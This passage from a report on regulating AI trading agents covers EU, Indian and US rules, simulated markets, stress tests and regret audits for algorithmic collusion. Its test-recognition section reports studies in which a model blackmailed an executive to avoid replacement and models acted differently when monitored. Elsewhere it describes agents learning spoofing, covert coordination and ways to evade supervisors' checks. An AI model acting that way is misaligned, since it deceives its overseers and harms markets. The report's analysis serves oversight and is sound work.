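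ESMA takes this duty to mean that algorithms "should be explainable", and that firms must be able to explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions. It does not say what counts as an explanation. If a firm had to trace each quote through the network, few neural networks would qualify. If a description of the agent's purpose, inputs and tested behaviour is enough, Bank A could comply without noticing the coordination. The second, weaker reading fits the word "general" better.

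Buying the agent from a supplier would not reduce Bank A's responsibility. ESMA says the contract must give the firm access to the algorithm's test documents and records, and the power to suspend it without the supplier's consent. These rights would be a considerable improvement for firms that now rely mainly on their suppliers' assurances.

A firm must retest an algorithm after a substantial update, and ESMA lists retraining among the changes that should make a firm consider retesting. ESMA also warns that small adjustments can add up to a large change that nobody has tested. If Bank A's agent retrained every night and widened its spread by 0.001 each time, the spread would go from 0.04 to 0.10 in 60 nights. Comparing each version with the previous day's would show a change of only 0.001, while comparing it with the last version Bank A formally tested would show that the spread had more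 than doubled.

The EU's AI Act adds little to the rules for these systems for now. ESMA says that AI-based algorithmic trading is not among the Act's high-risk uses, which have the strictest requirements, although the list is subject to annual review. Its absence from the list may matter more as firms adopt the technology. According to ESMA, some already use reinforcement learning or generative AI to produce trading signals that conventional algorithms turn into orders, often without human intervention.

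The FCA reviewed a sample of firms that trade with their own money (in August 2025, according to Deloitte's *Mind the gaps*). Most had a good understanding of their obligations under the existing rules, but their compliance varied significantly, the law firm CMS reports in *FCA: Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls*.

### India's category for black boxes

In February 2025, India's markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), issued rules on algorithmic trading by retail investors. The rules divide algorithms into white boxes, whose logic users can see and reproduce, and black boxes, whose logic they can't. Anyone who provides a black box must register as a research analyst and keep a detailed research report on each algorithm. If the logic changes, the provider must register the algorithm again. SEBI delayed the start of the rules and set April 2026 as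 the date they would apply to all brokers.

RTS 6 has no such category, so the same basic duties apply to Bank A's agent and to a ten-line program. India's black box category depends on what the user knows, not on whether anybody understands the algorithm. It covers both a simple rule that a vendor keeps secret and a neural network that its own developer cannot interpret. The vendor can easily write an accurate report on the simple rule, but the developer of the neural network can only describe how it was trained and how it behaves.

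The duty to register again could have more effect on learning agents. If retraining counts as a change of logic, an agent that retrains every night would need a new registration every day. Providers would probably retrain their agents less often, which would give the agents fewer chances to adapt to one another. SEBI also requires algorithmic orders to carry an identifier issued by the exchange, which the exchange could use to block one faulty algorithm without shutting out the broker's other clients.

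### Misleading signals without a guilty mind

Market-abuse law applies to some signals between traders. The EU's Market Abuse Regulation prohibits orders, trades and other behaviour likely to mislead the market about supply, demand or price, or to hold a price at an artificial level. The regulation expressly covers algorithmic trading.

Spoofing is the standard example. Suppose an agent displays sell orders for 20,000 shares just above the market price. Other traders expect the price to fall and cut their own offers from 50.02 to 49.98. The agent buys 5,000 shares from them and cancels its sell orders, saving €200. Because the saving increases its reward, a reinforcement learner could discover this by trial and error without being told that the sell orders were a bluff.

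In an EU regulator's administrative case, the firm could be liable even if the agent had no intent to manipulate, because this part of the regulation applies based on the orders' effect or likely effect. The firm could defend itself by showing that it had a legitimate reason and followed an accepted market practice. EU criminal law on serious manipulation, however, requires intent.

US futures law defines spoofing as bidding or offering with the intent to cancel before the trade happens. When a jury convicted the trader Michael Coscia of spoofing in 2015, the evidence included testimony from the programmer who built his software. Coscia had asked the programmer for large orders designed to avoid being filled. The developers of a learning agent might have asked only for profit, so their emails would contain no such request.

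Coordination fits these rules less well than spoofing does, even where the law does not require intent. The order for 5,013 shares, whose last two digits carry a private request, is real, and its sender is willing to trade on it. The two banks' wide quotes are real too. A regulator could argue that the agents were keeping the spread at an artificial level, but it would need to establish the normal level. Competition law is the more obvious route, although it also has difficulty with collusion that involves no agreement.

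A firm can report a suspicion before it solves these problems. Under RTS 6, monitoring staff must tell the compliance department about any trading that may break the rules, and compliance must assess it and act, which can include reporting it to the regulator. A report would let the regulator compare Bank A's records with Bank B's, but Bank A will make one only if someone there finds a steady profit suspicious.

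### Brunnermeier's objections to halts, shut-offs and approvals

Brunnermeier doubts that emergency controls will work as intended once AI agents understand markets better than their supervisors do. His Jackson Hole paper is openly speculative and focuses on adverse scenarios, but its objections apply to controls that regulators already use.

Circuit breakers pause trading after a large price move. Brunnermeier accepts that they have helped contain flash crashes by giving people time to work out what is happening. But trading agents can learn the rule and exploit it. If trading stops after a 10% fall and a share is already down 9%, an agent that would profit from a halt has an incentive to sell until the price reaches the limit. It might profit because the halt blocks a rival that still needs to trade, or because it has prepared for the auction that reopens the market. The price can also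 fall faster as it nears the limit because other traders hurry to sell before the halt, which economists call the magnet effect.

Brunnermeier also describes an "illusion" about kill switches. Algorithmic market-makers supply most of the liquidity in many markets, so switching them off could leave nobody to trade with. A kill switch could also leave a hedge unfinished. Suppose Bank A's agent has bought €5 million of bonds, and the switch cancels its order to sell futures as a hedge. If the bonds then fall by 1%, Bank A loses €50,000 that the hedge might have covered. Similar losses at many firms could lead to margin calls (demands for more collateral) and force further sales.

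This objection applies much more strongly to switching off a whole market than to switching off one agent. RTS 6 requires each firm to be able to shut down its algorithms without creating disorderly conditions, so Bank A should already have a plan for its unfinished hedge, but that plan will probably assume that other firms are still trading. Brunnermeier thinks a kill switch would be more credible if people had a separate market to fall back on.

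Brunnermeier's third objection is to human authorisation, which could take the form of a rule that a person must approve any action above a certain size. If the threshold is too high, the agent acts unchecked when it matters, and if it is too low, the person gets used to clicking "yes". If Bank A's agent sends 2,000 orders a day and each approval takes 30 seconds, one person would need almost 17 hours to approve them all. Reviewing the largest 1% would take only ten minutes, but coordinated quotes are of ordinary size and would rarely be among them. An approver who cannot understand an action approves it blindly however much time there is, so, as Brunnermeier points out, the rule makes a person liable without giving anyone control.

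### The case for limits and accountable people

The strongest evidence for simple limits comes from an error that did not involve AI. In May 2022 a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell shares worth $58 million but entered an order worth $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked $255 billion of the order. The rest went to an algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion of shares across Europe before the trader cancelled the order. The sales contributed to a flash crash in Nordic markets, after which ESMA and national regulators reviewed firms' pre-trade controls.

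The hard blocks stopped part of the order without anyone having to interpret it, although Citigroup should have set them to reject all of it. The human check failed because the trader could dismiss a pop-up window with 711 warnings without scrolling through them. Brunnermeier's worry about blind approval applies even when the mistake is easy to understand. The case also supports his broader conclusion that regulation should become simpler and more robust, since a fixed limit on order size is a simple rule.

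Supervisors can also hold people accountable for an algorithm that nobody can interpret. Under RTS 6, a designated person authorises each algorithm and senior managers approve the annual report, so they have a personal reason to insist on tight limits. US rules are similar. The SEC requires brokers with direct market access to block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits. FINRA requires the people mainly responsible for designing or significantly changing an algorithmic strategy for shares to register as securities traders. In 2024, FINRA told firms that its rules are technology-neutral and apply to generative AI. None of these people has to be able to read a neural network, but they remain responsible even if nobody can read it.

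Breeden considers a human check on every agent action unrealistic and says regulators may need more sophisticated governance and accountability frameworks. She disagrees with Brunnermeier more about trading halts than about human oversight. The Bank of England is experimenting with simulated markets, and she suggests using this work to explore whether faulty AI models call for new guardrails that could limit or stop trading across the market. Such a test should cover Brunnermeier's objections, especially what happens to liquidity when many agents stop at once.

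International standards are at an earlier stage. The Financial Stability Board, which brings together central banks, regulators and finance ministries, opened a consultation in June 2026 on sound practices for adopting AI responsibly. Its recommendations bind firms only if national authorities turn them into rules.

Accountability is least effective when the agent's behaviour is profitable and breaks no limit. The manager responsible for Bank A's agent would receive no alert about the 0.10 spread and would have little reason to look for a problem. A supervisor could give the manager a reason by requiring a justification for spreads that stay wide after the bank's own costs and risks have fallen. The manager could answer with tests of how the agent responds to rivals' quotes, which would not require reading its weights.

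## Simulated markets and supervisors' own AI

A bank can test how its own trading agent reacts to rivals' quotes, but it can't include a competitor's agent in the test. A central bank could build a simulated market, fill it with agents and watch them trade. In June 2026 the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, launched a project of this kind with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank.

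### What Project Logos simulates

BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) describes an agent-based model that the partners are building, a simulation in which each participant makes its own decisions and the researchers observe the combined result. The participants are simulated portfolio managers that decide how to divide money between investments. Some follow fixed rules, and language models run the others.

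A rule-based manager might keep 60% of its money in shares and sell some whenever prices fall by a set amount. A language-model manager could receive the same prices, news and limits but would have to interpret them itself. Because the researchers control the conditions, they can compare how the two managers interpret information, allocate money and respond to constraints over time. A planning sheet for BIS's *Project Logos* also lists stress and uncertainty as conditions to examine, and interventions that might change how the agents behave.

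The partners plan to produce a working prototype and a report, but no results appear to be out yet. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (late November 2026) described the Bank as still examining autonomous trading through Logos and mentioned no findings.

### Selling together without a signal

Logos focuses on correlated decisions. The BIS is concerned that firms relying on the same few language models might all respond to events the same way.

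In an invented example, bad news cuts share prices by 3%. Ten managers each hold £100 million of shares, and every £20 million they sell pushes prices down by another percentage point. If the managers follow rules, each sells £20 million once the total fall reaches their own trigger, which is 2% for the first, 4% for the second and so on up to 20%. If they instead use language models, they all use the same one and, in this example, all reach the same decision.

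| Managers | Shares sold | Total fall in price |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based, with different triggers | £40 million | 5% |
| Language models that all sell £20 million | £200 million | 13% |
| Language models that all hold | None | 3% |

Identical decisions can therefore make a market more or less stable, so the researchers need to find out which conditions produce each effect. Every manager in the example may also be doing what its owner wanted. Business Quarter reports that the Bank's Financial Policy Committee made a similar point in November, when it warned that agents could cause liquidity problems even while working as intended.

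In the simulated run on a fund, copies of one language model sometimes made different decisions, while the Q-learners acted together. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues conclude in *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* that the type of AI can be a source of instability. Any findings from Logos about language models may therefore not apply to reinforcement learners.

A finding that agents sell together would also not be evidence of hidden communication, because none of the managers in the example needs to know that the others exist. Measuring correlation could also miss collusion, because colluding agents may not trade alike. For example, if one agent orders 5,013 shares to signal a partner to stay out of the closing auction, the first agent trades and the partner does nothing. Hall worried about both herding and collusion in 2024, and *Bank of England warns AI trading agents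 could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that he raised both again in November 2026. Logos, as the BIS describes it, addresses only herding.

### Learning how an agent reacts

Logos could still help with unreadable agents because its method does not depend on reading them. Researchers change an agent's situation and record what it does, which gradually reveals its reaction function, or how its actions depend on what it observes. Hall pointed out that people predict each other this way, without interpreting anyone's brain cells.

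Hall was more cautious about simplified explanations of a neural network, because the same explanation can fit several networks that differ in small but important ways. Testing the agent itself avoids this problem, though the results cover only the situations tested. He therefore proposed three additions to ordinary stress tests, which mainly check performance and whether a firm would stay solvent.

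**Adversarial scenarios.** In 2014, researchers changed a photograph of a panda too slightly for people to notice, and a neural network confidently classified it as a gibbon. Hall asked whether a tiny change in market prices could similarly turn a trading agent's "buy" into a "strong sell". If so, an agent that copes with price drops of 10% and 20% might still fail at a drop of 14%.

A tester can't try every scenario. Twenty inputs with five possible values each produce about 95 trillion scenarios, which would take 3,000 years to test at a thousand a second. An adversarial test instead uses software to search for dangerous scenarios. The software makes a small change to a scenario, keeps the change if the agent's order becomes more dangerous, and repeats.

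**Hidden incentives to amplify shocks.** Flo, Hall's imaginary trading program, might learn that it earns most when markets are unstable, and nobody would notice on an ordinary day. A tester could check for this by simulating a 5% fall in prices twice. In the first version, several large funds must sell if the fall reaches 6%, and in the second, only if it reaches 15%. If Flo sells heavily only in the first version, it has probably learned to profit from forced sales. The tester could not tell whether Flo was trying to trigger those sales or merely expected them, but its orders would deepen the fall either way.

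New training can overwrite what a network learned earlier, and other agents can influence what it learns next, so an agent that passed its tests in March and retrained every night until June may react differently to the same scenarios. The tester should rerun the scenarios regularly and keep some of them secret from the developers, who might otherwise train the agent to pass.

The UK Parliament's Treasury Committee has called for AI-specific stress tests. *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026) says the Bank of England is analysing AI scenarios and working with international partners to simulate herding by trading agents. It adds that the simulations could explore how to include public policy aims in an agent's objective. For example, a developer might penalise an agent for selling into a falling market, then check whether a group of such agents causes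 smaller crashes. Neither the scenario analysis nor the simulation work is yet a test that a firm's agent must pass.

### Changing one rival's quote

The same method can test for the coordination between Bank A and Bank B. In this invented test, Bank A's agent faces two scenarios with identical news, client orders and bond holdings. Bank B keeps its spread at 0.10 throughout the first scenario, but in the second it narrows its spread to 0.04 for one round and then returns to 0.10. The tester runs each scenario 200 times and averages the results.

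| Round | Bank B, first scenario | Bank A's agent | Bank B, second scenario | Bank A's agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Only Bank B's quote differed, so it caused the change in Bank A's quote. The size of the reaction is also suspicious. By round 3 Bank B was back at 0.10, and Bank A's agent could have undercut it with a spread of 0.09. Instead it quoted 0.02, giving up most of the income it could have earned at 0.09, as a punishment would.

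One innocent explanation is that the agent treated the narrow quote as a sign that the bond had become safer to trade, and took two rounds to change its estimate. The tester could check by having a third dealer, Bank C, post the same quote. If the agent reacts the same way, it is probably responding to the price, not to Bank B in particular. If it doesn't react, the case for coordination is stronger, although Bank B might just be better informed than Bank C.

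Even then, the test would not show that Bank B's agent responds to Bank A's, or that anyone agreed to anything. If the test found no reaction, it would show even less, because the agent might respond only to two narrow quotes in a row, or to the size of an order, which the test did not vary.

### Agents that recognise a test

Goldstein argues that AI agents do not know the difference between an experiment and a real market. The argument applies to a Q-learner with a table of prices, but it is much less convincing for language models. Breeden warned in Sintra that some models behave differently in testing than in real use.

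In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues asked models to judge whether 1,000 prompts and transcripts came from tests or real use. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people and 0.5 for guessing. This shows that the model could often recognise a test when asked, but not that it would act differently when it did.

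In *Agentic Misalignment*, also from 2025, Anthropic had its Claude Opus 4 model play an office assistant that could blackmail an executive to prevent its own replacement. The model blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real, compared with 6.5% where it wrote that it was in a test. Whatever convinced the model that a run was real may also have influenced its choice, so the gap does not isolate the effect of that belief. Both results come from older models, but the more recent GPT-6 Astra also sometimes wrote less when told about a monitor.

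Suppose a trading agent recognises 80% of simulated sessions as tests, and breaks the rules in 2% of those sessions and 20% of the others. The tester would record a rate of 5.6%, while the rate in the real market could be 20%.

More realistic simulations would help, but they are hard to build. Invented companies or unusually tidy prices could reveal that a market is artificial. If the simulation uses real history, a language model may have learned in training what shares did after a famous crash. A firm could replay its agent's own recent inputs, which are both realistic and new to the model. But recorded rivals cannot respond if the agent places a different order, so a replay shows only the agent's first reaction.

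A tester can also vary the clues, for example by mentioning surveillance in the agent's instructions. If the agent then trades differently, the firm should distrust its good results in other tests. Hall wanted testing to establish whether an agent values compliance itself "rather than just not getting caught", and this comparison would be a simple place to start.

### The rival that is missing

The second objection applies even if the agent never notices the test. Bank A's agent might keep a spread of 0.10 against Bank B's agent but quote 0.05 against a simulated dealer that follows a fixed rule. Testers who used only the simulated dealer would conclude that the agent competes well. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) notes that recent incidents have shown how hard it is to control both individual agents and the dynamics between them. Tests of one agent at a time can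 easily miss problems that arise from those dynamics.

A regulator could ask both banks for copies of their agents and run them together. The copies would need to include the agents' memories and notes as well as their weights, because a convention might depend on what happened in earlier trading. With 40 dealers there are 780 possible pairs and 9,880 groups of three, so the regulator would probably start with those whose quotes already looked unusual.

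Training new agents in a simulation would not be an adequate substitute for testing the agents that firms actually use. It could show that coordination is possible, but the new agents might settle on a different convention from the one in the market. The published plans for Logos do not mention testing firms' own agents. Central banks may therefore learn from its results which designs tend to herd, but not which particular firms have agents that coordinate with each other.

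### Linking the authorities' AI to private firms

Jon Danielsson and Andreas Uthemann, economists who study the risks AI poses to financial stability, have proposed that financial authorities develop their own AI engines and connect them directly to those of private firms. An authority could then use its engine to query each firm's AI about how it would respond to a shock.

Suppose the authority asks three firms how they would respond to a rise of 0.50 percentage points in government bond yields. Using their systems, the firms answer that they would sell £2 billion, £1 billion and nothing. The authority estimates that each £1 billion of sales adds 0.10 points to yields, so it asks again about a rise of 0.80 points. The firms now say they would sell £3 billion, £3 billion and £1 billion, including the sales in their first answers. Together these sales would take the rise to 1.20 points, which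 none of the firms could have worked out alone.

The Bank already runs exercises with several rounds, in which firms learn how others have acted and reconsider their own actions. Breeden thinks AI should transform this work. She suggests that central banks might eventually use a "digital twin" of the financial system to simulate how its participants interact. Direct links could make such an exercise fast enough to repeat for thousands of scenarios.

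Firms would also have to share less data, since the authority needs only their agents' answers, not their whole portfolios. But the authority could not tell from an answer alone whether it came from the agent that trades. A firm could connect a more cautious version, deliberately or because nobody had updated the link. The authority could require a record of the exact version and compare its answers with the firm's actual trades the next time yields rose.

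Firms' systems might also use the links to signal to each other. When the authority asks its second question, each firm's system learns something about how the others answered the first. Over many rounds, agents could learn to send signals through their answers, as the negotiating agents may have done through their proposals. Randomly changing some of the figures would make this harder, but would also make the exercise somewhat less accurate.

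### A more capable model for the supervisor

Brunnermeier proposes that supervisors should have a more capable model than the firms they oversee have. It might notice when an agent is exploiting a rule and anticipate strategies that a weaker model would miss. But the supervisor would have to stay ahead permanently, which would be expensive.

A supervisor would also have to choose between using the most capable model and using one it could inspect and run itself. Breeden said that openly available models may be only four to eight months behind the best closed ones. A supervisor could examine an open model's weights and run the model on its own computers, but trading firms might have something better. If it rented the best closed model, it would have the same model as many of the firms and depend on the same supplier. A government could require developers to give supervisors a new model before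 anyone else, though the advantage would last only until the general release.

Running costs depend on how much the model reads. If each of the FCA's billion rows a day took 50 tokens and a million tokens cost $1, the bill would be $50,000 a day, or about $18 million a year. A statistical screen that passed on only 1% of the rows would cut that to about $180,000 a year. These prices are invented, but they suggest the model doesn't need to read everything to be useful. The larger expense would probably be the staff who maintain the system and investigate what it finds.

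The Bank's current uses of AI are far more modest, and none of those Breeden described in her April letter is used to supervise trading agents. The letter describes tools that help forecast economic growth and bank distress, assistants that summarise documents and write code, and early work on language models that extract data for bank supervisors.

Even the best model could not decode arbitrary symbols without records of what the agents saw and did. The UK's regime for overseeing critical suppliers to the financial system could cover AI companies, but the Treasury had not designated any suppliers when Breeden wrote. The regime is also designed to prevent disruption to services, so it would not necessarily let a supervisor investigate how a supplier's model trades.

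### Whether one unreadable system can check another

A supervisor's neural network would be as hard to interpret as the trading agents it checked. If its only output were a verdict that two agents were not colluding, people would have to judge that verdict by the network's past accuracy. They would also need to know whether it made the same mistakes as other checks.

Suppose a firm's monitor and the supervisor's model each miss 20% of collusion cases. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 4% of cases will escape both. If they share an underlying model and fail on the same cases, 20% will escape both, and the second check adds nothing. A supervisor would therefore benefit from using a different kind of model from the firms, even if it were slightly less accurate.

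The supervisor can avoid much of this problem by asking its model for evidence that people can check. The model might search millions of scenarios and find one in which Bank A's agent punishes Bank B for a narrow quote. An investigator could then rerun that scenario, have Bank C post the same quote, and confirm the reaction without trusting the supervisor's model or interpreting either neural network. The investigator would still need working copies of the agents, and Bank A might dispute whether the scenario was realistic.

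A search that finds nothing is harder to interpret, because the agents may not be coordinating or the model may have missed the convention they use. The supervisor could estimate how often the model misses conventions by planting some in test agents, as Denamganaï did, and counting how many it finds. But planted conventions may be easier to find than those that agents develop themselves.

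## Judging algorithms by outcomes and redesigning markets

Even if an investigator reruns Bank A's agent and confirms that it punishes Bank B for a narrow quote, the regulator may be unable to act, because collusion law usually depends on whether competitors made an agreement. Some economists and computer scientists would judge an algorithm by how much profit it gives up, which doesn't require reading its messages. Brunnermeier would also change the market to make coordination harder to sustain.

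### Why collusion law looks for an agreement

Under current readings of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, competitors are liable for collusion only if they reached an express agreement by communicating. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) cites earlier rulings, from 1939 and 1946, that found illegal collusion without such an agreement. By 1993 the Supreme Court was calling tacit collusion "not in itself unlawful".

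Judges had practical reasons for this. They cannot observe a seller's intentions, and two sellers with the same price may have colluded or may simply have watched each other. There is also no obvious remedy. In 1988 Judge Breyer asked how a court could order a firm to set prices "without regard to the likely reactions of its competitors". For example, a petrol station may keep its price up, without any agreement, because the station opposite would match any cut, and a judge can hardly order its owner to ignore that.

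Courts accept circumstantial evidence, but they want parallel prices plus something that tends to rule out independent decisions. In the Nasdaq case, recorded calls between dealers helped provide that additional evidence.

The gap may remain for trading agents, because they can coordinate through prices alone or through a private convention that an investigator cannot read. Even if a replay test showed that one agent's message had changed the other's behaviour, a court would still have to decide whether two programs can make an agreement that no person at either firm knew about.

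Goldstein argues that the standard may need to change. He says regulators look for communication or intent because they believe people would struggle to sustain collusion without it. Reinforcement learners store the results of past actions in a way that may lend itself to collusion, so a lack of communication is much weaker evidence that they aren't colluding. He thinks the case for changing the standard is even stronger for price manipulation.

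Goldstein does not say what the new standard should be, and his evidence comes from simulated agents that trained together. He also overstates the difference between algorithms and people. Nasdaq's dealers avoided odd-eighth quotes for years, and the SEC never claimed that they had all met and agreed on it. This may weaken his argument about algorithms, but it strengthens the case for looking at outcomes in general.

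Azzutti, Ringe and Stiehl, in *The Regulation of AI Trading from an AI Life Cycle Perspective*, call existing requirements obsolete and "perilously inadequate" for AI trading. This criticism seems wrong about order limits, which can stop a runaway agent even if no one understands it, but it is much closer to the truth about collusion that no human intended.

### What a seller could have earned

Hartline and colleagues propose an audit that uses a seller's own records. They consider inspecting the algorithm's code, but a neural network's code reveals little about its behaviour. They also doubt that a regulator could test an algorithm on enough simulated inputs, and they cite Volkswagen, whose cars behaved differently in emissions tests than on the road.

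Their audit measures calibrated regret, the extra profit a seller would have made by consistently replacing one price with another:

regret = max over σ of (1/T) × Σ [u_t(σ(p_t)) − u_t(p_t)]

Here p_t is the price the seller charged in period t, T is the number of periods, and σ is a replacement rule, such as "charge $8 whenever you charged $10". The profit u_t(p) is (p − c) × x_t(p), where c is the cost of one unit and x_t(p) is the number of units the seller would have sold at price p. The calculation uses rivals' actual prices.

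In this invented example, each unit costs a seller $4. On the first day the seller would have sold nine units at $8, for a profit of 9 × ($8 − $4) = $36.

| Day | Price charged | Profit at $6 | Profit at $8 | Profit at $10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (busy) | $10 | $24 | $36 | $30 |
| 2 (quiet) | $6 | $16 | $8 | $0 |
| 3 (busy) | $10 | $24 | $40 | $36 |
| 4 (quiet) | $6 | $18 | $12 | $0 |

The seller earned $30 + $16 + $36 + $18 = $100. If it had charged $8 whenever it charged $10, it would have earned $110. Replacing $6 with any other price would have reduced its earnings, so the regret is $10 over four days, or $2.50 a day.

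A weaker test compares the seller's profit with what it would have earned from one fixed price. The best fixed price here is $8, which would have earned only $96, so the seller would pass. Its ability to distinguish busy days from quiet ones raises its profit enough to hide its overcharging on busy days. Hartline and colleagues give a similar example, in which a seller uses private information about demand to collude and still passes the weaker test.

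Low regret is evidence of independent conduct because collusion requires restraint. Suppose the seller charges $10 on busy days only because a rival would retaliate if it charged $8. The formula ignores retaliation on later days and counts the $10 that the seller gave up by not charging $8. A seller with almost no regret was already charging close to its most profitable price each day, so it was showing little of the restraint that collusion requires. If every seller has almost no regret, none of them could gain much by changing its prices while the others kept theirs the same.

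In the earlier example from Dou and colleagues' market, a speculator that orders 125 units could earn about 7 more per period by ordering 167 while its rival holds back. That shortfall is the same whether the algorithm has learned that large orders lead to punishment or has discarded them after a run of bad luck. A regret audit could therefore catch over-pruning, which produces no reaction for a trading venue to detect.

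The audit also allows sellers to change prices together when they have a good reason. For example, hotels in a business district all charge more midweek, and each would lose money by refusing to. But Judge Breyer's objection still applies to the audit. The petrol station owner who expects an immediate response to any price cut will have high regret without having agreed to anything. Hartline and colleagues accept this consequence. They treat prices that depend on the threat of later punishment as collusive, and consider algorithms that plan around rivals' responses a problem.

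In 2025, California and New York instead enacted laws that try to stop algorithms from sharing information. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2026) criticise these laws in *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*. Programs that learn from the same market influence each other's results, so each one's past prices can contain useful information about the others. The researchers prove that, in some games, a broad class of learning programs cannot both eliminate their calibrated regret and avoid creating such information. A strict ban could therefore prohibit programs that compete well. However, the proof constructs particular games, so it does not show that every real market has this problem.

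### Data and error rates

For each round, the regulator needs the price, the quantity sold, and the probability that the algorithm would choose each possible price. It does not need the algorithm's code or its rivals' records.

The audit uses the probabilities to estimate what would have happened at other prices. Suppose a seller charges $8 in one round out of ten, chosen at random, and sells nine units each time. The audit counts 90 units for each of those rounds and zero for the rest, for an average of nine per round. This works only if the algorithm sometimes tries other prices, so the 2024 audit requires every price to have some chance of selection in every round. Sellers can meet this condition by occasionally picking a price at random.

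The regulator chooses a tolerated level of regret, r, and an error rate, α. If α is 5%, the audit gives two guarantees:

- A seller with regret of at most r passes at least 95% of the time, provided it has experimented enough.
- A seller with regret of at least 2r fails at least 95% of the time, provided its regret is that high at every cost the regulator considers plausible.

There is no guarantee for a seller between r and 2r. The number of rounds that is enough for both guarantees is:

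T = 2 × ln(2k²/α) × (k × P/r)² × (1/π + 1)²

Here k is the number of possible prices, P is the highest price, and π is the lowest probability of choosing any of them. Suppose a seller offers one item per round at one of five prices up to $1 and uses each price at least 1% of the time. With a tolerance of 5 cents a round and an error rate of 5%, the formula gives 1.4 billion rounds, which would take about 45 years at one round a second, or 16 days at a thousand a second.

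A tolerance of 5 cents might be too high. In a simulation described below, a seller charging well above the competitive price had regret of about 1.2 cents on the same scale. To guarantee catching that seller, the regulator would have to lower the tolerance to 0.6 cents, which would raise the data requirement to about 98 billion rounds. These are worst-case figures, and a real audit might need much less data. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) restates the guarantee and recommends that regulators require learning algorithms to reduce their regret towards zero.

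### Honest sellers that fail and colluders that pass

Many honest sellers never use some of the available prices. A shop might always charge $2.99 and never $3.00. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, therefore dropped the requirement that sellers try every price. Their version assumes that an unused price would have brought the highest sales consistent with the evidence, and they call the result pessimistic regret.

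Suppose a seller whose units cost $4 sells nine a day at $8 and never tries $9. People rarely buy more when the price rises, so it would have sold at most nine a day at $9. The audit assumes it would have sold all nine, earning $45 a day instead of $36. The seller's pessimistic regret is therefore $9 a day, even if no customer would have bought at $9.

An honest seller can therefore fail because it has not experimented or because its algorithm is poor at maximising profit. Hartline and colleagues think it is up to the seller to provide enough evidence. They also consider it acceptable for a seller to fail because of a poor algorithm, since good ones are readily available and a profit-seeking firm has no good reason to use a bad one. This is easier to defend for an online shop than for a trading firm, which might have designed its agent to give up profit to reduce risk.

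A colluding seller can pass the test if the regulator doesn't know its costs. In the 2025 simulation, two Q-learners with costs of $0.10 and $0.20 usually settled on prices of $0.60 and $0.65, above the highest competitive prices of $0.50 and $0.55. At its true cost of $0.10, the first seller's estimated regret was about 1.2 cents a round, twice the researchers' example threshold of 0.6 cents. But a high price is more reasonable for a product with a higher cost, so if the regulator thought the seller's cost might be $0.30, the estimate fell to about 0.3 cents and the seller passed without any deception.

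The audit also evaluates only what the algorithm did, so a program that decides at random whether to collude will pass if it happens to compete.

Audits that examine one firm at a time can also miss collusion. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Collusion with Competitive Marginals*, show that bidders can reduce a seller's revenue by making their bids vary together, while each bidder's own record still looks competitive. They argue that regret audits could miss this too if honest bidding is noisy enough. Comparing pairs of bidders would reveal the pattern, but in 24 days of real auction data they found that honest pairs' bids often moved together strongly as well. A screen with a threshold high enough to avoid flagging those pairs would miss weaker coordination.

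### From shop prices to dealers' quotes

Hartline and colleagues designed the audit for sellers with a fixed cost per unit. A dealer's cost can change within seconds and depends on hedging, existing holdings and the chance that the client knows something the dealer doesn't.

In an invented example, Bank A and Bank B both quote a spread of 0.10 on a bond priced around 100. Clients send 100 orders a day for €500,000 each, and each bank gets half of them. Bank A earns €250 per order before costs. With a spread of 0.09, it would earn €225 per order but win all 100 orders.

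| Bank A's cost per order | Daily profit at 0.10 | Daily profit at 0.09 | Regret per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| €0 | €12,500 | €22,500 | €10,000 |
| €100 | €7,500 | €12,500 | €5,000 |
| €200 | €2,500 | €2,500 | €0 |

If the regulator accepts that an order might cost Bank A €200, the audit finds no regret. The audit would therefore need the bank's hedging records and risk estimates, and someone would have to judge whether they were reasonable.

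The original formula treats each round's profit as complete, so the audit would also have to value the bonds that a different quote would have left on Bank A's books. A dealer that wins twice as many orders may end the day with a large position, and its profit then depends on how the price moves overnight.

Trading orders need a different calculation. A speculator chooses how much to buy or sell, and a larger order changes the price at which the speculator trades. To calculate the speculator's regret, the regulator would have to estimate how orders the speculator never placed would have changed the price.

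Markets are easier to audit than shops in one respect. An exchange has every member's orders and knows its own matching rules, so it could calculate which trades a different quote would have produced at that moment, without requiring the agent to quote at random. Researchers have used a similar approach on procurement auctions, where they could see every bid. The exchange's calculation would become less reliable once other traders had time to respond.

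### Move 37 and asymmetric understanding

An outcome test works best on a system that does not adapt to the test. Brunnermeier illustrates this with aspirin, which doctors prescribed for seven decades before anyone explained how it worked. They could rely on observed results because testing aspirin does not change how it acts. A trading agent, however, might learn which behaviour its supervisors penalise and find another way to earn the same profit.

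His Jackson Hole paper of August 2026 calls the underlying problem asymmetric understanding. He says someone understands a system well enough to answer a particular question if learning more about its inner workings would not change their answer. Understanding is asymmetric when one party understands the other well enough to predict its responses, but the other's best account of the first is systematically wrong.

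Suppose a supervisor believes that Bank A's agent widens its spread when the bond becomes riskier. The supervisor can then predict the agent's quotes on volatile days, but not how it will react when Bank B narrows its spread. Meanwhile, the agent may have learned from experience which trades lead to an inquiry.

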